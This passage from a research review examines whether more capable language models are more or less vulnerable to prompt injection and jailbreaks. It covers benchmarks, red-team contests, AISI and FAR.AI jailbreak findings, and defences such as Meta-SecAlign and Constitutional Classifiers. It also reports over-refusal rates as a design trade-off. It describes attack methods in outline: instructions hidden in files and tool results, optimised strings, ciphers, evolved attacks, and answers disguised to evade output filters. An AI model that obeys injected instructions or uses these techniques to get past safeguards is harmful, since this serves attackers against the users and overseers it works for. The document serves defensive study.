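The closest recent test supports the worry that models better at following instructions are more vulnerable to prompt injection, but it is small. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method against prompt injection, and an appendix compares three Llama models before and after that training. It ranks their instruction-following ability, from lowest to highest, as Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Before the training, Llama 3.3 70B was the most vulnerable on every benchmark in the comparison. The training made attacks succeed less often on all three models.

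Two of these models have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference between them. But Chen and colleagues compared only three models, all from Meta, and had to assume that Meta trained them in much the same way.

Their results for two Qwen models show the same pattern and suggest a partial explanation. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking software, injected instructions succeeded in 3.4% of cases against Qwen3-4B and 26.7% against the much stronger Qwen3.6-27B. The larger model also completed 89.7% of the users' own tasks, compared with 43.3% for the smaller one. An agent that often fails at its user's task will often fail at the attacker's task too, so some of the rise in attack success must come from greater competence. But the completion rate for users' tasks only about doubled, while attack success rose almost eightfold.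 Unless the attackers' tasks were much harder than the users' tasks, the larger model probably also followed the injected instructions more often. The two models come from different generations, so something other than capability could have made the larger one more likely to follow them.

A 2026 study by Yu and colleagues tested more model sizes within one family, Qwen2.5. They gave the models 480 prompts built from 40 injected instructions, most of them simple tests of whether the model would obey.

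| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 75 | 32.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 91.7 | 37.5 |
| 3 billion | 100 | 37.1 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 47.0 |
| 14 billion | 100 | 42.5 |

Vulnerability rose overall up to 7 billion parameters and then fell slightly. The fall is small enough to be chance, and the researchers ran the largest model in a compressed form, which may have changed its behaviour. The smallest model's failures on ordinary tasks suggest that some attacks failed because it didn't understand them. That can't explain the jump from 3 to 7 billion, since both models did the ordinary tasks perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B also did them perfectly, but the attacks on it succeeded only 27.1% of the time, less often than on any of the Qwen models. The choice of developer therefore made at least as much difference as a fourteenfold increase in size.

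The models failed even though they had information about which text was an instruction. Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to tell whether a command was something the user wanted done or just text to be processed. The classifiers scored 0.92 for both models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and the right answer. Like the models that recognised harm but still complied with a jailbreak, these models didn't reliably act on a distinction they represented internally.

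### What the hidden instruction asks for

The success rate of injected instructions against commercial models can depend heavily on their content. Chen and colleagues ran the same benchmarks on several of these models. SEP hides an ordinary, harmless instruction in a document, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide instructions to misuse a tool. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | SEP | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
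|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 22.7 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5 | 52.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9 | 0.1 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.6 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.7 | 53.8 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

GPT-5 almost never misused a tool for the attacker, but it followed harmless hidden instructions more often than GPT-4o did. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern. A model that did not treat text in documents as instructions would have low numbers in every column, as the Llama model does after Meta-SecAlign training. The two newer commercial models may instead resist mainly when an instruction looks suspicious or would cause harm. That would protect users from many real attacks, but it is a different ability from distinguishing instructions by their source.

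Other explanations are possible. The companies may run hidden filters that react only to dangerous tool use, or may have trained their models mostly on attacks against agents. SEP is also a demanding test, because it counts an attack as successful if any of six versions works.

### A public contest and a broad benchmark

Two studies from 2026 cover many more models, and neither found that capability reliably predicts vulnerability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The models worked as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final reply to the user.

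Attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every model, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because these rates count individual attempts, they are lower than the share of scenarios that attackers eventually broke, which was 13 of 37 for Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The correlation between attack success rates and GPQA Diamond scores was −0.31, so more capable models were slightly safer, but with only 13 models, a correlation that size could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% of the time on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability, which matches the results of a 2025 contest on attacking agents.

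Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against stronger models, with success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. In most scenarios, success required the agent both to carry out the harmful action and to hide the attack by meeting certain conditions in its final reply. When agents carried out the harmful action, they also met the reply conditions 42% of the time for Haiku, 37% for Sonnet and 24% for Opus. Dividing the success rates by these figures suggests that the three models carried out the harmful action in roughly 3.1%, 2.7% and 2.1% of attempts, so Opus still did best, but by proportionally less. The calculation is approximate because a few scenarios had only one of the two requirements.

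Strong models can fall for attacks that weaker models don't, such as requests written in ciphers that weaker models can't read, but the contest gives some evidence that prompt injections don't follow this pattern. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus. The attacks that worked on the most resistant model therefore seem to exploit a weakness that all the models share. Since every model in the contest could read ordinary instructions well, these results don't rule out weaknesses in formats that only some models understand.

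The second study, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), tested 19 models as agents working through a computer's command line. The researchers combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks hidden in places such as files, settings and program output, and carried out more than 26,000 attack runs without any added defence. Another language model judged that, on average, 19.6% of these runs influenced the agent's actions or decisions.

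Attacks succeeded on GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, compared with 12.6% for GPT-5.4, a newer model, and 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano, a smaller one. GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. It also completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, more than any other model. This roughly fits the concern that a model that follows its user's instructions diligently will also follow injected ones. But GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of the users' tasks, and attacks on it succeeded about half as often, so a model can be nearly as good at those tasks while following injected instructions much less often.

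GPT-5 did poorly here despite its near-perfect result on AgentDojo. The two benchmarks use different attacks and give the agent different tools, and many of the attacks in *INFUSE* look like routine software chores, such as changing a version number. Attack success rates also depended heavily on the software around the model. When the researchers replayed successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, only 22% worked again.

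Across 16 of the models, excluding GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between attack success and MMLU-Pro scores was −0.28, again too weak to distinguish from chance. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to be more vulnerable (a correlation of about 0.50), but longer runs by the same model were no riskier than shorter ones. There was no consistent trend with size. The larger model was safer in the Llama and Gemma families, but in Qwen2.5 the attack success rate rose from 20.9% at 14 billion parameters to 25.7% at 32 billion.

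The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn that a spending limit cut this model's runs short, so it may have stopped before the attacks could take effect. An automatic check for traces of the attack on the computer gave 11.4%, but it can also count harmless actions that happen to match.

### Training a model to rank its sources

If a model can learn whose instructions to follow, its skill at following instructions should help it resist prompt injection. The basic idea is to give each source a rank. The developer and the user may give instructions, and web pages, files and tool results supply only information. Meta-SecAlign teaches this ranking in several steps:

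1. The software around the model labels each piece of input by source, and puts untrusted material in a section of its own. The attacker can write anything inside that section but can't change the label.
2. The researchers take ordinary tasks that come with some text to work on, and insert an unrelated instruction into the text. For example, the user asks for a recipe, and the text contains the name of a dish followed by a question about yoga.
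3. The original model answers the user's task without the inserted instruction. This becomes the preferred answer. It also answers the inserted instruction alone, which gives the rejected answer.
4. Training on about 19,000 such examples makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

The last step minimises this quantity for each example:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

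An answer's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the gap between the two gains widens.

Neither answer is a refusal, and the inserted instructions ask for nothing harmful. The model therefore has to learn to resist them by using their source, or some shortcut that happens to work in training, rather than by detecting harmful content.

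Chen and colleagues found that an earlier version of the method taught the model a shortcut. It always put the inserted instruction at the end of the text, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. On AgentDojo the last instruction was often the user's request, and the model sometimes gave an empty reply. When the researchers put about half of the inserted instructions at the start instead, the share of users' tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed rose from 15.5% to 84.5%. A test that measured only attack success would have favoured the earlier version, even though it completed far fewer tasks.

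With the shortcut removed, the trained model was better than the original at some kinds of instruction-following. When Chen and colleagues asked both models to reword sentences that were themselves commands, the original did so correctly 19.8% of the time and the trained model 78.9%. The two scored about the same on a general test of instruction-following (44.2% for the original and 44.7% for the trained model).

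Independent results from *INFUSE* support the method. In that benchmark, the training cut attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model was slightly more vulnerable before the training and slightly less vulnerable after it, but both differences could be due to chance.

Some models can apply a ranking without extra training. *INFUSE* tested five models on a set of especially vulnerable tasks, reminding them after every step to follow only the user's original instruction. Average attack success fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The comparison is a little uneven, because most of the models faced fewer tasks with the reminder than without it. Gemma 3 12B also became noticeably worse at its users' tasks, while two other models became better. A similar warning had not stopped the larger models in the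 Inverse Scaling Prize from getting worse, but most of those had not been trained to follow instructions.

Determined attackers can still get past this training. Chen and colleagues used GCG to search for strings that would make each trained model obey an injected command. The attack succeeded on 20.7% of examples for the 8-billion-parameter model and 47.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one, down from 87.0% and 98.1% before training. The larger, more capable model was still more vulnerable to this attack after learning the ranking. Anyone can run the attack on Meta-SecAlign because its weights are public.

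The ranking also depends on a clear boundary between instructions and information, but some tasks blur it. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment to match. The agent must take the amount from the notice while ignoring any other instructions in it. Meta-SecAlign handles that example, but it offers no protection when the agent has to work out for itself which sources to trust.

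It also does not protect against jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whose instructions the model has learned to follow. Giving the developer's instructions priority over the user's could help, but only if the model recognises that a disguised request conflicts with the developer's rules.

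## Expert testing and public contests across model generations

Most of the experiments so far used fixed prompts, optimized strings or a language model as the attacker. Tests of deployed systems add skilled people, who can change tactics after a refusal and spend hours on a single target. But these people attack the whole system, so their results can't separate the effect of the model's capability from the effects of its safety training and filters.

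### Hours of expert work

In December 2025, AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems answered about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so the attacks caused little of the accuracy loss known as the "jailbreak tax".

AISI's main evidence of progress is that the first of two systems released six months apart took 10 minutes to break, and the second took over 7 hours. The testers broke the first with an attack that was already public but had to invent a new one for the second. The times therefore partly measure whether a developer had dealt with known attacks, which depends more on the developer's diligence than on the model's capability.

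Each time is also a single result from one team. If testers have the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work, the times for two equally secure systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The testers' progress probably makes the difference look too small. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team has built more sophisticated attacks each time developers have made progress.

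In one model, finding a universal jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so the time can vary widely even when capability stays the same. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in defending a narrow set of topics. Some of it may come from the topics themselves, because AISI notes that misuse is easier to block without hurting ordinary users when few harmless requests resemble it.

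The time needed to break recent models from different companies also varied, from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Under the same assumption, equally secure systems would differ that much about 18% of the time, so one such pair is weak evidence of a real difference in security. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Attackers can switch off any filters around open-weight models and easily remove their refusals.

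AISI's times are not estimates of how long an outsider would need. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the testers the written reasoning of its monitoring models, unreleased prototypes, and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack parts of the system separately. Separate attacks could show how much of the system's resistance comes from the model itself.

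### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

AISI also compared capability with robustness across models and found only a minimal correlation (R² = 0.097). The data came from a public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, with AISI among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers' paper, reaches the same conclusion from the same data, which Davies also showed in the talk, so the three sources are not independent evidence.

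Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models from eight companies, without knowing which model each agent used. Each of 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools, a set of rules and something it must not do, such as reveal another patient's medical records. Attackers could talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. Automated judges scored the attempts, and AISI's experts ruled on appeals.

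About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts worked, or roughly 3.4%, but every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and planted instructions succeeded in 27.1%.

The correlation with capability comes from replayed attacks, not these live results. The organisers selected successful attacks, ran them on a range of models, and compared each model's average failure rate with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. People wrote the attacks but could not adapt them to each model during the replay.

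An R² of 0.097 means that GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The correlation is about 0.31, with more capable models slightly safer. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of the same size in their later contest on hidden instructions. If the comparison covers the 19 models the organisers tested on their benchmark of selected attacks, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The contest is therefore better evidence that capability doesn't guarantee robustness than that the two are unrelated.

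OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability benchmarks, but was not correspondingly harder to attack. Release date predicted robustness no better than capability did.

Reasoning time made little difference either. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust, and longer reasoning did almost nothing for o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, was no more robust than Gemini models that don't. This is surprising because the agents had explicit rules to reason about, and Zaremba and colleagues had found that reasoning helps most when the rules are clear. Many successful attacks imitated the developer's instructions or the model's own reasoning, which may explain the result, since a model could have reasoned carefully about the wrong rules.

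The organisers also warn that the success rate against o3 may be inflated because the model joined the contest late, after attackers had had weeks of practice. The same problem affects any comparison over time that uses live attackers, because newer models face more experienced people.

### Successive releases of one family

Researchers can avoid this problem by sending the same prompts to each new release. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) did this with 726 prompts that 26 professional red-teamers had written. Half included an image, and the other half were text-only versions of the same attacks. Human raters scored each response for harm without knowing which model had produced it. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with each older model followed by its successor.

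| Model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62 | 61 | 63 |
| Pixtral Large | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39 | 47 | 31 |
| Qwen Omni | 34 | 35 | 33 |

The GPT and Claude models became easier to attack, while the Pixtral and Qwen models became slightly harder. The exact increases for GPT and Claude are uncertain because the paper's main text gives lower rates for the two older models (at most 7% for GPT-4o and under 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) than its appendix, which is the source of this table. Both sets of figures show increases, and those based on the main text are larger.

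The raters also changed between the two rounds, from a group of 17 to a group of 12. A stricter second group could make newer models look worse, but that effect should appear in all four families, and two improved.

Part of the increase is probably because the newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer outright refusals than their predecessors. Developers often want fewer refusals, because this can mean less over-refusal. All the prompts were adversarial, so the study can't show whether the newer models also became more helpful with harmless requests.

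For the GPT models, the whole increase came from prompts with an image. Part of it may be another case of comprehension helping the attacker, if GPT-5 understood images better than GPT-4o. That can't explain all of it, because 211 of the 363 image prompts paired a harmless picture with harmful text, which GPT-4o could already read well.

The *RetroCoT* attack gave the opposite result for the same two generations. It often worked on GPT-4o models but never on GPT-5 models. A new release can evidently be less vulnerable to one kind of attack and more vulnerable to another.

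*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) shows a weakness of fixed prompts. Mitra used a program to evolve new attacks against each of four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. The program sorted attacks by strategy, encoding and type of harm, and kept the best one for each combination. The success rate is the share of these attacks that drew a harmful answer. Mitra ran the models without a company's filters, so the results describe the models themselves.

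| Model | Parameters (billions) | Plain requests: harmful answers (%) | Evolved attacks: harmful answers (%) | Evolved attacks: not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 | 5.2 | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 5.2 | 19.0 | 45.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 11.3 | 33.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 33.9 |

Each generation was larger than the last, but Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable and Gemma 4 the least. Mitra ran the program only three times per model. Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, but three runs are too few for a statistically significant result. The 400 plain requests give firmer evidence, because a rise from 5.2% to 11.3% is too large to be chance if the requests are independent.

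Gemma 3 seems to have been more willing than Gemma 2 to answer harmful requests in general, with no special weakness to jailbreaks. Compared with the plain requests, the evolved attacks multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 4.3 for Gemma 2 and 4.0 for Gemma 3. The comparison is rough because the two columns count different things. Pal found a similar pattern across model sizes.

Mitra suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disrupted its safety training. Changes in the training data or method could also explain the result, as could greater capability, if the evolving attacks were able to exploit it. Gemma 4 also accepts images, so Google was evidently able to fix or avoid the cause.

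Attacks evolved on one generation succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on another. On Gemma 3, attacks evolved on other generations succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, but new attacks could reach 33.7%. A model can therefore become less safe even while the success rate of an old set of attacks falls.

The topics on which attacks succeeded also changed. The success rate for cybercrime fell from 83% on Gemma 3 to 2% on Gemma 4, but the rate for misinformation was still 53%. This resembles the uneven coverage that AISI found in commercial systems. These figures depend on a small language model's verdicts about which responses were harmful. A larger model's verdicts matched 74% of the harmful verdicts it checked. An earlier version of the paper counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made the rates two to three times as high.

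### Tests of systems released in 2026

AISI continued to break new systems in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, possibly in the same test. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology, which suggests that OpenAI had extended its stronger defences to cybersecurity.

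Hours of expert work may become a less useful measure as testers automate more of the search for jailbreaks. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star also reports that the team used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to one unnamed system until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture.

Resistance to jailbreaks can also be measured by how much an attack costs. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading systems in July and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports estimates of $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6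 Sol and estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

All four were among the most advanced models at the time, so differences in capability can't easily explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. The attacks recombined known techniques and were meant to represent an attacker with little skill. An expert can do better, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The two best results are therefore compatible with AISI's record of jailbreaking every system it tests.

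Developers' reports are easier to interpret when they separate the model from its filters. Anthropic, for example, sells the same model in two forms. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. Testing Fable therefore measures the model and its safeguards together, while testing Mythos comes closer to measuring the model alone.

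The results for the previous version, released in September, also differ with the strength of the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1 while its filters were on. Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, had mixed results on standard safety tests compared with the older, less capable Mythos 5.

Filters also make it harder to decide what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5 launched in June, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the queries that the safeguards caught. A person who gets an answer from such a system may not have got it from the stronger model. Within days of the launch, a well-known AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI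 Jailbreak*.

A few weeks later, Fable 5 returned from a suspension with a new filter. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in over 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique that had prompted US export controls. The figure covers only one known attack, but the new filter shows how quickly a developer can change a system's resistance without making the model more capable.

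OpenAI reports that, in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures appear to reflect the models' own refusals. Hacking ability also rose over the same period, reaching the level that OpenAI's system card calls "Critical", but OpenAI credits the gain in resistance to new training techniques.

Some of that gain could be over-refusal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives results for both harmful and harmless requests to an open-weight model. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. If every harmless request it didn't comply with counts as a refusal, the harm gap is about 70 percentage points. This figure is useful because users of an open-weight model can remove any filters, but it doesn't measure resistance to determined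 attackers.

### Why one correlation is weak and the other strong

The contest's R² of 0.097 and the 0.83 that Panfilov and colleagues found with automated attackers can both be right, because they describe different relationships. Panfilov's team related success to the gap between attacker and target, and much of the variation they explained came from differences between attackers, which ranged from weak models to strong ones. In the contest data, every model faced the same collection of attacks, so only differences between targets could contribute to the R².

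The range of models also affects R², which measures how closely results follow a line, not how steep the line is. With the same slope and scatter, R² is lower over a narrower range. The contest used only leading models, while Panfilov and colleagues compared models across a much wider range of capability. If capability had the same effect in both studies but its spread were a third as wide in the contest, R² would fall from 0.83 to about 0.35. If other influences also scattered the results twice as widely, it would fall to about 0.12.

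The contest results can be expected to show more scatter because differences in developers' safety work remained in that calculation. The organisers kept the Claude models, which were the most robust in their data. Panfilov and colleagues partly removed such differences by leaving out the early Llama models with heavy safety training.

The attacks and the requests also differed. Panfilov's attackers relied on persuasion, which a more capable target may be better at resisting. The contest's attackers used any method that worked, including forged instructions from the developer, and often tried to make an agent misuse a tool or leak data.

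Researchers could learn which of these differences matters most by replaying the contest's attacks on Panfilov's targets, or by running the automated attackers against the contest's agents. The contest is the better guide to how well a new commercial system will resist human attackers, and its results give little reason to rely on the model's benchmark scores.

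## Whether safeguards must be as capable as the model they protect

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise, they argued, attackers will use advanced abilities that the weaker mechanisms cannot detect.

### Three versions of the requirement

Being "as sophisticated" as the model could mean that safety training must cover every format the model can follow. This is necessary if refusals don't carry over to formats outside the safety training data. The requirement would be wrong if models reliably refused harmful requests in formats that safety training left out.

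The requirement could also apply to separate filters, which would have to understand whatever the model understands. A filter that can't decode Base64, for example, can't flag a harmful request or answer written in it. Wei and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because more capable models may be able to hide information in subtler ways. A weaker filter that stopped encoded attacks without blocking harmless text in the same encodings would be a counterexample to the requirement.

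A third version of the claim is that safety effort must grow as fast as capability, because each new ability gives developers more formats to test and defend. It would be false if a developer kept successive models equally hard to jailbreak while spending a shrinking share of its resources on safety. It is hard to test precisely because effort and capability have no common unit.

### A proof about weaker filters

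Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a form of the claim that filters must be as capable as the model they protect. They use time-lock puzzles, which seal a message quickly but take a set amount of computation to open. An attacker seals harmful instructions in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model that computes for long enough can recover the instructions and follow them. If such puzzles exist, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

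The proof shows only that some model would be impossible to protect in this way, and the model it constructs is contrived. It also applies only to filters that lack full access to the model's internals, so it doesn't rule out detectors that read the model's activity.

A filter as powerful as the model wouldn't necessarily be enough either. Ball and colleagues point out that someone would then have to ensure the filter itself was safe. They also prove that in some cases even a filter that computes for longer than the model cannot distinguish the model's harmful outputs from its harmless ones.

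### A guard as capable as its target

Huang and colleagues tested the requirement on filters directly, using their bijection-learning attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They added a guard model, a separate model that blocks harmful inputs and outputs, and tried three different models in that role. They gave each guard a prompt describing the task but no special training. The attacker had up to six attempts at each harmful request. The researchers also sent 100 harmless requests in the same kind of code, once each.

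| Guard | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 65 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | near 0 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 64 | 0 |

Of the two weaker guards, GPT-4o-mini let most attacks through, while Haiku blocked nearly everything written in code, whether harmful or not.

Using Sonnet as its own guard cut the number of wrongly blocked requests from 12 to none, a difference too large to be chance. But it reduced attack success by only 10 points, essentially the same as GPT-4o-mini's 9. It also tripled the number of calls to Sonnet, because each request needed an input check and an output check as well as an answer.

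Sonnet, acting as the guard, caught only about one in five of the harmful answers that would otherwise have counted as successes. This estimate assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to work on every request. The success rate over six attempts was 73.8% without the guard and 63.8% with it, which corresponds to about 20% and 16% per attempt.

Using a guard as capable as the target removed the false alarms in this experiment but did not provide much protection. One likely reason is that the guard, as a copy of the target, shared its weaknesses, and the researchers had chosen an attack that worked well on that target. The guard had an easier task, because it had to judge the conversation without answering the request. If the effort of answering were what mainly impaired Sonnet's judgement, the guard should have done much better. It may have needed training in what to look for.

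### Training a smaller guard

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guards trained this way. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a model without safety training to generate example requests and answers from the list. They then varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. They trained one classifier to check inputs and another to check outputs. The output classifier scores an answer as the protected model writes it, so the system can stop it partway through.

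Capability did help these guards. Among classifiers of five sizes trained on the same data, the larger ones caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false alarms. But more training data and more kinds of transformation also helped, so better training can probably offset some of the disadvantage of a smaller guard.

In the first prototype, both the classifiers and the model they protected were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the system. None found a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so classifiers as capable as the model they protect can still block many harmless requests.

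The researchers then built classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of permitted content and recalibrated thresholds. In tests on chemical-weapons requests, these classifiers reduced jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%, even though the attacks used techniques and transformations left out of the training data. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of topics, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%, far below the earlier 44%. Because the new classifiers used a less capable model, the improvement came from training and calibration.

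### Checking answers as well as requests

A guard may not need to decode a request if the answer is in plain language. On a sample of prompts from the prototype's testers, an input classifier reduced attack success from about 14% to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Attackers can get around an output classifier by having the model disguise its answer too, for example by replacing sensitive terms with harmless ones. A guard that checks only the answer may not detect the disguise.

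For this reason, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. To save computation, a lightweight detector screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the lightweight detector reads the protected model's internal activity. The table compares the four designs. A "serious jailbreak" is one that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

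| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Two stages, with internal detector | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds roughly 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The page also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is only about a third.

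The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker. It had only one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, but its true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand, above the first design's measured rate of 0.019. The designs also protected different models, and the test questions and rewards changed. Attackers have still defeated deployed classifiers.

These systems are evidence against a strict requirement that a filter be as capable as the model it protects. The classifier in the final design is based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and protects the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Zhu and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 could not decode four ciphers that Opus 4.5 could, so a Haiku-based guard may sometimes have to protect a model that can read formats the guard cannot. Training on coded text may close some of that gap, and the internal detector may close more.

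Safeguards now need less computation, which is also evidence against the idea that safety effort must grow as fast as capability, at least if effort means computation. Howe and colleagues' experiments provide similar evidence, since the computation needed for adversarial training grew more slowly than that needed for pretraining. But safeguards also take human work. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final design alone, and researchers had to find the weaknesses of each earlier design before they could fix them. Nobody has published enough about this work to compare its growth with that of capability.

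### Refusing or decoding unreadable text

A guard can also block text it can't decode. Sharma and colleagues trained their 2025 input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, so it did not have to decode every possible code. How many harmless requests this blocks depends on how many people use codes for harmless reasons. Suppose 0.1% of ordinary traffic is harmless coded text, and a guard blocks 96% of it, as Haiku did in Huang and colleagues' test. Refusals would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, which is nearly twice the total refusal rate of Anthropic's final design.

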